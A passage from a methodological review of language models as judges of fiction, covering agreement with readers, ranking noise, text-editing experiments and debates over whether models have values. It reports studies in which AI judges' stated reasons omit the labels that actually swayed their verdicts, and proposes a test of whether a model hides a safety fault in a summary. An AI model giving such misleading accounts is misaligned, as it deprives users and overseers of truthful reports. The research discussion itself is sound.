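The researchers had Llama score each quality in a separate prompt, so that a high score for fluency would not raise the score for originality. They told Llama it was "an objective text evaluator", although the paper describes the role as a literary critic. Each prompt defined one quality and requested a score from 1 to 5, a reason of up to 30 words and a short supporting excerpt. The researchers set the temperature to 0.2 and ran every prompt three times.

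For the human-written stories, elaboration, meaning richness of detail, was the only one of the eleven qualities with a Kendall's tau above 0.30, at 0.31. Overall creativity reached 0.23 and surprise only 0.01. The correlations for surprise, effectiveness, novelty and usefulness couldn't be distinguished from zero. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.31 means that Llama and the readers put about 66% of pairs in the same order. For surprise, they agreed on about 50%, which is the level expected by chance.

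People's and Llama's judgements of creativity also seemed to reflect different qualities. The stories that people found creative were usually those they found novel, original and surprising. Llama's creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and had no clear relationship with surprise.

These results come from one open model released in 2024, and Tutone and colleagues did not test whether leading models do better. Each story also had only 2.2 human ratings on average, which makes the human scores noisy. If two readers' scores typically have a correlation of 0.3, even a judge that perfectly predicted the average opinion of a large crowd would reach a tau of only about 0.5. The tau of 0.31 for elaboration is respectable given that limit, but the 0.01 for surprise still means almost no agreement.

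### Judges trained on readers' choices

Model judges have done best on larger datasets, often after being trained for the task. Fein and colleagues' LitBench treats the story with more Reddit upvotes as the better one in each pair. Older posts have more time to collect votes, so LitBench keeps only pairs in which the more upvoted story is also the newer one. It also balances the lengths, because longer stories had won 65% of the time.

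Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs, GPT-4.1 in 70% and the small Llama 3.1 8B in 58%. A version of the same Llama model trained on about 44,000 other pairs reached 78%. Writing out reasons before choosing lowered the accuracy of one kind of trained judge to 72%.

The trained judge did less well on new stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, then showed 46 people the stories the judge ranked best and worst for each prompt. People chose the higher-ranked story 57% of the time and the lower-ranked one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test. The trained judge's rankings may partly reflect preferences specific to Reddit, whose users skew male, educated and middle-aged.

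*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which a judge had to pick the preferred story from four. GPT-4o picked it 66.3% of the time and the researchers' own trained judge 75.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. But four other language models had usually proposed which story should count as preferred, and people then checked that choice. People ranked the stories themselves only where the models strongly disagreed. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with other models.

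*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) compared model scores for 600 new novels with their average Goodreads ratings. Scores from a small model trained on readers' reviews matched the ratings better than GPT-4o's did. The model worked from a summary of the plot and characters plus some excerpts, so this is only indirect evidence about judging complete texts.

Researchers were still using LitBench as a test in late 2026, for example in *EnGRICH* (2026). But newer models don't necessarily share experts' preferences. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 compared sections of research papers written by human experts with versions written by the same two models, and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the setup. After the researchers adjusted the scoring criteria using a separate set of expert texts, the human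 versions scored higher. The same approach might work for fiction, but the rankings would no longer show the model's own preferences.

The same problem affects LitBench. In three of their six prompts, Fein and colleagues told the model to predict which story would get more upvotes. A model can do that well even if it would choose differently from Reddit users when asked which story is better.

### Why ranking systems is easier than ranking stories

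Chhun and colleagues found that models agreed well with people about which story-writing programs were better, but much less about individual stories. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that help explain this. A model judge scored 150 narratives by people and 150 by language models on a scale of 1 to 5. The human texts averaged 2.69 (standard deviation 0.76) and the AI texts averaged 2.02 (standard deviation 0.55).

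With 150 texts on each side, the gap of 0.67 points is almost nine times its standard error, so the judge's preference for the human group is almost certainly not due to chance. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the judge is less reliable on individual pairs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human text outscores a randomly chosen AI text only about 76% of the time.

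Ranking ten single stories is even harder, because they may all be about equally good and there are no other texts to average over. Lu and colleagues found that repeated judgments of the same text were only 40% consistent across three runs. Repeating the session removes some of this noise, but not the errors that the model makes every time, such as overrating one story for its length. Many of those errors cancel out in an average over 150 texts.

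A benchmark that ranks story-writing models may therefore be sound even if its judge is too unreliable on individual stories to be used to choose between "The Orchard" and "The Ferry".

### How much agreement is possible

People often disagree about stories, so a model's ranking can't match every reader's. The 16 enthusiasts in the GrAImes study agreed closely about whether a story was credible, with a reliability above 0.90. Their reliability was −0.44 on whether it offered a new vision of its genre, so there was no shared answer for a model to match.

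*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) shows how to calculate the highest agreement a judge could reach with individual readers, although it used research reports instead of stories. Five experts compared each of ten pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. This is possible because a perfect judge could agree with individual experts more often than they agree with each other.

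Suppose that each expert picks the more popular report with probability p. Two experts agree if both pick it or neither does, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58,

which gives p = 0.7. A judge that always picked the more popular report would agree with a given expert 70% of the time, so GPT-5.5 was already close to the limit. With only ten pairs, its true agreement could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

Some tests raise the limit by leaving out difficult cases. Chen and colleagues used only creative-writing pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed clearly. This makes it easier to tell whether a judge is competent, but high accuracy on such pairs doesn't carry over to stories that divide readers.

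For rankings, the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of the model's ranking × reliability of the human ranking).

In Otsuka's study, rankings from different o3 sessions had an average correlation of 0.40. If any two readers have a correlation of 0.30, the average ranking of three readers has a reliability of 0.56. The correlation between a single o3 session and that average would then be only about 0.47, even if o3 and the readers had exactly the same underlying preferences. Averaging seven o3 sessions would raise this to 0.68, and also using 20 readers instead of three would raise it to 0.86.

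With ten stories, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so a study with seven sessions and three readers could easily miss perfect underlying agreement between the model and readers. The study needs more readers and more stories, and every reader should rank the same set under the same instructions as the model. The researcher can then split the readers at random into two halves and correlate their average rankings. If the halves barely agree, a low correlation with the model is weak evidence about the model.

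### Disagreement doesn't prove that a model has its own taste

Suppose that twenty readers rank "The Signal" first and a model ranks it last. The model may rank stories lower for something that the readers enjoyed. But it may also have missed a plot twist, ranked the story lower because it came last in the prompt, or broken a tie at random. Even a random ranking would disagree with nearly every reader, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a model ranks stories by unusual criteria.

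In Otsuka's study, Gemini's rankings were nearly random, so they would probably have shown almost no correlation with those of any group of readers. NotebookLM's ranking never changed, so a low correlation would be harder to attribute to noise, though it wouldn't rule out a stored answer.

Researchers can test judges for a preference without asking any human readers. Nik Khah and Bahreini did this to find out whether judges preferred predictable stories. They repeated the analysis for "more creative" while holding constant the same judge's answers about which story was "better", to test whether predictability affected its creativity judgments beyond its general view of quality.

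Human rankings still help narrow down the explanations. If the model's ranking matches them for most of the set but places every story with an unhappy ending lower, the researcher can test for that preference on new stories. If the disagreements follow no pattern and change from session to session, they are probably noise.

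## From a ranking to a claim about a model's values

Suppose a model ranks "The Orchard" first, and a researcher concludes that training taught the model to value quiet domestic fiction. That conclusion combines six claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How far Otsuka's study gets |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this order | The full answer, with prompt, date and model version | Yes, for all six systems |
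| It repeats the order | Several fresh sessions | Clearly for NotebookLM and Grok 3, weakly for three others, not for Gemini |
| The order survives shuffling and rewording | Different story orders and several prompts | No test |
| A feature of the text causes it | Versions of a story that differ only in that feature | No test |
| The same preference appears with new stories and tasks | Fresh stories, and tasks other than ranking | No test |
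| Training produced the preference | Copies of one model trained on different data | No test |

Even the second claim is uncertain for NotebookLM, because it may have returned a stored answer. Otsuka acknowledges that the study can't establish causes, but still writes in the abstract of observing "implicit value systems shaped by RLHF", which is the sixth claim.

A model can do badly on the second test and still pass a later one. Gemini's rankings barely repeated, but it would still have a preference if, over a hundred sessions, it scored a story an average of two points higher with a sad ending than with a happy one.

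### Why ten stories can't identify a feature

Ten stories differ in length, theme, tone, setting and much else, so many descriptions will fit any ranking of them. In this invented example, two descriptions fit perfectly:

| Rank | Story | Words | Share of the story about grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Orchard | 3,600 | 80% |
| 2 | The Ferry | 3,100 | 65% |
| 3 | The Signal | 2,700 | 50% |
| 4 | The Harbour | 2,000 | 20% |
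| 5 | The Winter Guest | 1,500 | 10% |

The model may prefer long stories or stories about grief. More sessions with the same five stories won't show which, and neither will more stories if the longer ones are again the ones about grief.

The researcher needs stories in which theme and length vary independently. She could write four versions of "The Orchard", a long and a short one in which the family is grieving, and a long and a short one in which the family is quarrelling over an inheritance. If the grieving versions average 88 (long) and 87 (short), and the quarrelling versions 82 and 81, then theme changes the score by six points and length changes it by one.

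Otsuka's stories have the same problem. Sonnet 4's average ranking, roughly reconstructed from the four published patterns, has a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 with word count. The two longest stories, B and F, come first and second, and the shortest, H, comes last. The correlation is also about 0.7 for o3, but about 0.2 for Grok 3, 0.1 for NotebookLM and −0.4 for ChatGPT-4.5.

If length had no influence, two or more of six unrelated rankings would pass the usual significance threshold only about 3% of the time. So length may have influenced Sonnet 4 and o3. But the writers may have spent the most words on their best ideas, in which case both models could have been rewarding the ideas. Readers can't tell which from the paper, because it reports no other feature that varies between the stories.

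A researcher with more information would face the opposite problem. Nine numerical features can reproduce any ten scores exactly, as long as none is redundant. And anyone who tries 20 unrelated features one at a time has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation.

### Changing the text

Moëll tested features by editing five passages, from *Beloved*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, *Mrs Dalloway*, *The Great Gatsby* and *1984*. Moëll wrote six weakened versions of each by hand, and DeepSeek R1 scored all 35 texts out of ten in five runs. A second model, Qwen QwQ, scored them once. The table shows the average number of points lost.

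| Edit | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary: common synonyms for unusual words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery: no metaphors or sensory details | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm: short sentences of uniform length | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Voice: generic, neutral prose | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Structure: complex sentences broken into fragments | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

This is much better evidence about what affects a score than any ranking of unedited stories. Breaking up the structure lowered scores nearly seven times as much as simplifying the vocabulary, and vocabulary had the smallest effect with both models. The QwQ figures are rough, though. Its scores fell more when only the voice was edited than when all the edits were combined, possibly because it ran only once and one of its voice evaluations failed.

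Repeating the runs also changed two of the DeepSeek findings. In the first run, simpler vocabulary didn't lower the score, and the combined edit lowered it by slightly more than the sum of the separate losses. Over five runs, simpler vocabulary lowered the score slightly, and the separate losses added up to 8.1 points, well above the combined loss. Moëll suggests that the combined loss is smaller because a badly damaged text has few points left to lose.

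The losses vary widely between authors. Removing the voice by rewriting in neutral prose lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points but Orwell's by only 0.4. Woolf accounts for about half of the average voice loss, and the other four passages lost about 1.5 points on average. Breaking up the structure lowered Fitzgerald's score by 6.2 points, compared with an average of about 1.9 for the others. With five other passages, voice could easily have ranked above structure, or rhythm above both. Moëll's significance tests treat the 25 losses for each edit as separate observations, although they come from only five passages.

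The edits that the experiment compares also differ in size. In the opening of *Beloved*, the vocabulary edit only replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger". The voice edit rewrites the whole passage as "The house at 124 was haunted. It had a malevolent presence", which also removes the baby.

All five passages are famous, so the model may have recognised them and kept their scores high after light edits. Moëll used only one prompt and had no human ratings. If readers would take off as many points as the model did for each edit, the results describe good prose rather than a peculiarity of the model.

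A follow-up could use new stories and ask editors to adjust the edits until they seem equally damaging. It should also include a careful paraphrase that editors consider as good as the original. If the model marks that down too, something other than the intended feature is affecting its judgment. The researcher should also add features as well as remove them, for example by giving a plain story a distinctive voice and removing the voice from a vivid one.

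### Stronger and weaker versions

An edit can also be made at several strengths. If a model prefers "The Orchard" to "The Ferry" because "The Orchard" is melancholy, it should usually still prefer "The Orchard" after an edit makes that story slightly more melancholy.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran this kind of test on statements about possible events. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from the least to the most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the statement never fell as the statement became more desirable.

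Across 16 model setups, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models chose directly between two versions of the same statement, they picked the more desirable one 97.3% of the time, but they did not apply that order consistently when comparing the versions with something else. Reasoning raised the GPT-5.4 models' pass rates, with the smallest model's rising from 25.3% to 58.2%.

The test fails a whole series for a single small dip, although most series rose overall. But it passes a model whose choices don't depend on the feature at all. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, and its probability of choosing a statement varied little across the seven versions.

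A reader may like some ambiguity in a story but dislike a lot of it, so preference needn't rise steadily with the amount. Ajayi and colleagues left out statements about books, films and games because spending more time on them brings diminishing returns. For stories, the researcher should look for a pattern that repeats across several stories, such as a peak at moderate ambiguity, and not expect the strongest version to rank first.

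### What the comments show

The comments that accompany a ranking give reasons for each story's score, but those reasons may not be what determined it. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek R1's reasoning often praised "precise vocabulary" and "word choice", yet removing this feature lowered scores the least. Or the model may value vocabulary, but a few synonyms may do little harm. Heavier vocabulary edits would help to distinguish these explanations.

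Other experiments show more directly that judges leave out the real reasons for their verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added source or date labels to each answer. Judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and on creative writing, source labels mattered more. The judges' explanations cited qualities such as clarity or fluency and never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested six kinds of irrelevant information, including the author's age, gender and education, and found that judges rarely acknowledged it even when their verdicts changed sharply. The stated reasons also changed with the label in Haverals and Martin's label experiment.

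Otsuka's prompt adds another difficulty by asking for a table with the score before the comment. A model writes from left to right, so unless it reasoned before answering, as o3 does, it wrote each comment after the score the comment is supposed to explain.

Otsuka's word counts are even weaker evidence. Of the 60 words in the six systems' top-ten lists, 20 appear in the prompt's opening line or four criteria, counting only exact matches. Grok 3 has seven such words, ChatGPT-4.5 five, o3 four, Gemini two, and NotebookLM and Sonnet 4 one each. A model's use of "originality" or "resonance" therefore shows that it followed the criteria, but not that it would have chosen them. Other frequent words, such as "consciousness" and "identity", may just describe the subjects of the science fiction stories.

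Word counts also ignore whether a comment is praise or criticism. Otsuka takes o3's list of top words as a sign that the model values beautiful, emotional style, but the list includes "exposition", a word critics often use to complain that a story explains too much. Reading the sentences that contain the word would show whether o3 uses it that way.

Otsuka also points out that Grok 3's top ten words exactly match those of its cluster. They have to match, because the cluster consists of the same 70 comments.

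Comments are still useful for suggesting experiments. If o3's comments repeatedly mention too much exposition in Story D, the researcher can cut the exposition and see whether the story moves up. If it doesn't, the exposition was probably not the reason for the low score.

### New stories and new tasks

A preference that appears in edited versions of "The Orchard" may depend on something particular to that story. The researcher should predict which version the model will prefer, then repeat the edit on perhaps ten new stories by different writers. If the model had no preference, the predicted version would win in at least nine of the ten stories only about 1% of the time.

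A harder test is to give the model new tasks, such as recommending one of two stories to a reader, choosing which of two openings to continue, or writing a story with no instructions about style. If the model ranks quiet stories highly but never recommends or writes them, the preference may appear only when it is playing a critic.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models' choices consequences by requiring the models to do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had earlier let models write about anything they liked, then written questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred those questions to all the ordinary kinds. What the models wrote freely thus predicted what they chose in a different task, and a study of literary taste should look for the same sort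 of link.

The models' preferences among types of question were also similar, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models. They agreed less on professional tasks, where the median correlation was around 0.5 to 0.6.

Other studies found weaker links between stated preferences and behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. Didenko and colleagues cite a comparison of questionnaire answers with free-text responses from the same models, with a median rank correlation of only 0.04.

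In their own results, changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift models' scores on cultural values by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed similar. The more modest claim "Grok 3 likes quiet endings more than Sonnet 4 does" may therefore hold up better than "Grok 3 likes quiet endings".

### Do consistent choices reveal values?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that models have real values. The study asked 23 models to choose between two possible events at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. In the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled groups of three events produced circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single scale of utility, or how strongly a model prefers each event, predicted larger models' choices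 better than smaller models'.

Two further findings suggest that this scale does more than summarize the answers. The researchers could estimate an event's utility from the model's internal activity while it processed the description. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

They also argue that apparent inconsistency can hide a preference. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. But it always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000. On this view, answering "A" both times indicated indifference between the car and $3,000.

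*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) supports the same view. Models choosing between investments were almost perfectly consistent, and all of them avoided risk to some degree. But the investments differed only in expected return and risk, two numbers that are far easier for a researcher to vary than the qualities of a story.

By contrast, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models largely construct their answers in response to how researchers ask. They gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

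They also had models compare job application letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results for several values, and affected the preference for long-term thinking more than any other change they tried. Changing the model's role, for example from hiring manager to career coach, also changed the results for several values, but by less.

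The two groups disagree most directly about GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o's preferences survived translation, typing errors, rewording and new option labels, and found high correlations. But every version still forced a choice between two options, whereas Khan and colleagues changed the form of the answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited and don't show that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid.

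Consistency alone is also weak evidence of values. If a program always picks the longer story, its choices never form a circle, fit a utility scale perfectly and follow the same rule with every new set of stories, but nobody would say that it has literary values. Evidence of values has to come from what the model's choices depend on and whether the same preference guides its behaviour elsewhere.

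For fiction, a sensible compromise is to collect judgments in several formats, with and without written reasons, and to make claims only about preferences that appear in all of them. Otsuka used only one format, so Grok 3's consistency is evidence of a stable response to that prompt, and the study can't show whether it also reflects a broader taste.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger, and they suggest that overlapping training data is the reason. Otsuka's six systems don't show this agreement. Ten stories and noisy rankings are too little evidence to contradict the larger study, but they don't show a literary taste shared by all the models.

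### Did training produce the preference?

Training, in a broad sense, produces everything a model does, so it is more useful to ask which data and stage of training produced a particular preference than whether training did. Otsuka points to human feedback, while Mazeika and colleagues suspect the earlier stage in which models learn to predict text.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of convincing evidence in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained copies of three small open models on them.

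The more often a group's answers appeared in training, the more often the model agreed with that group. On questions covered in training, this preference was even more lopsided than the data. A weaker preference also appeared on questions that training had not covered. Since the copies of the model differed only in the mixture of answers they were trained on, the mixture must have caused the difference in their preferences.

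The experiment also shows why it's risky to attribute a model's preferences to the last stage of training. Some copies first learned to favour one group by imitating example answers. A second round of the same training on a balanced mixture largely removed the preference, but DPO on a balanced mixture left most of it in place. Someone who knew only that the final stage was balanced DPO could not have predicted which group the model would favour.

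Liu and colleagues also found that smaller models picked up larger models' preferences when trained on their answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions. A model could therefore acquire a preference that no human annotator had expressed.

*Value Drifts* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that human feedback is the main source. It found that most of a model's values came from the stage in which the model imitates example answers. Later training on widely used preference data changed those values little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. Preference training could override the earlier values when the researchers made the values in the two answers differ more.

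Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found have no obvious source in training. For example, models avoided long, tedious tasks, even though developers often reward them for doing such tasks. But the researchers did not vary the training, so it may still have produced these preferences in some unexpected way.

A study of literary taste could begin with an open model whose developers have published its successive stages, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did for predictable writing. If a preference for quiet stories appears only after preference training, that stage is the most likely source. The researcher could then train copies of the model on pairs of stories in which the quieter one is preferred 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, keeping length and everything else as similar as possible. If the copies' preference for quiet stories rises with this percentage and carries over to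 new stories, that would show that such training can produce it.

It still wouldn't show that the same thing happened to Claude Sonnet 4 or Grok 3. Showing that would require access to the companies' training data and earlier versions of the models.

### Taste and moral value

"Values" can mean standards for good writing or standards for right and wrong. A reader can think *Crime and Punishment* a great novel without approving of murder, and a model can likewise give a high score to a story about a murderer. None of Otsuka's four criteria is about whether a story is morally good, so the rankings are at most evidence of the model's taste in writing.

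The experiments on both sides of the debate about models' values mostly concern moral, political and cultural questions. Their methods can be used on fiction, but a model that answers questions about carbon taxes consistently won't necessarily be consistent in judging prose.

A researcher could test for taste by changing how a story is written while keeping its events and moral outlook the same. Suppose that in "The Signal" an engineer discovers a fault in a space colony's air supply and hides it. If the model ranks the version with plainer prose higher, and does so again when the engineer reports the fault instead, it probably has a taste for plain prose.

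To find evidence of a moral value, researchers need to change a story's moral content while keeping the quality of the writing the same. If the model ranks the story lower whenever the engineer hides the fault, the ranking may reflect disapproval of the deception. But it may also reflect a preference for the other plot as more exciting, or a general aversion to unpleasant material. Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoided obscene questions, and a similar aversion could lower the score of a violent story that condemns violence.

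A better comparison keeps the deception in both versions and changes only whether the story presents it as admirable or shameful. Human readers should first confirm that the two versions are equally well written. If the admiring version then scores lower across many stories and kinds of wrongdoing, that would suggest that the model's scores depend on what a story endorses and not just on what it depicts.

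The researcher then has to test the model outside fiction. One test is to ask it what a real engineer should do after finding such a fault. Another is to have it summarise a safety report that contains a serious fault deep in the data, tell it to keep the summary positive, and check whether it mentions the fault. If the model marks down stories that praise deception but leaves the fault out of its summary, its rankings reflect a preference about stories and are poor evidence that it values honesty.
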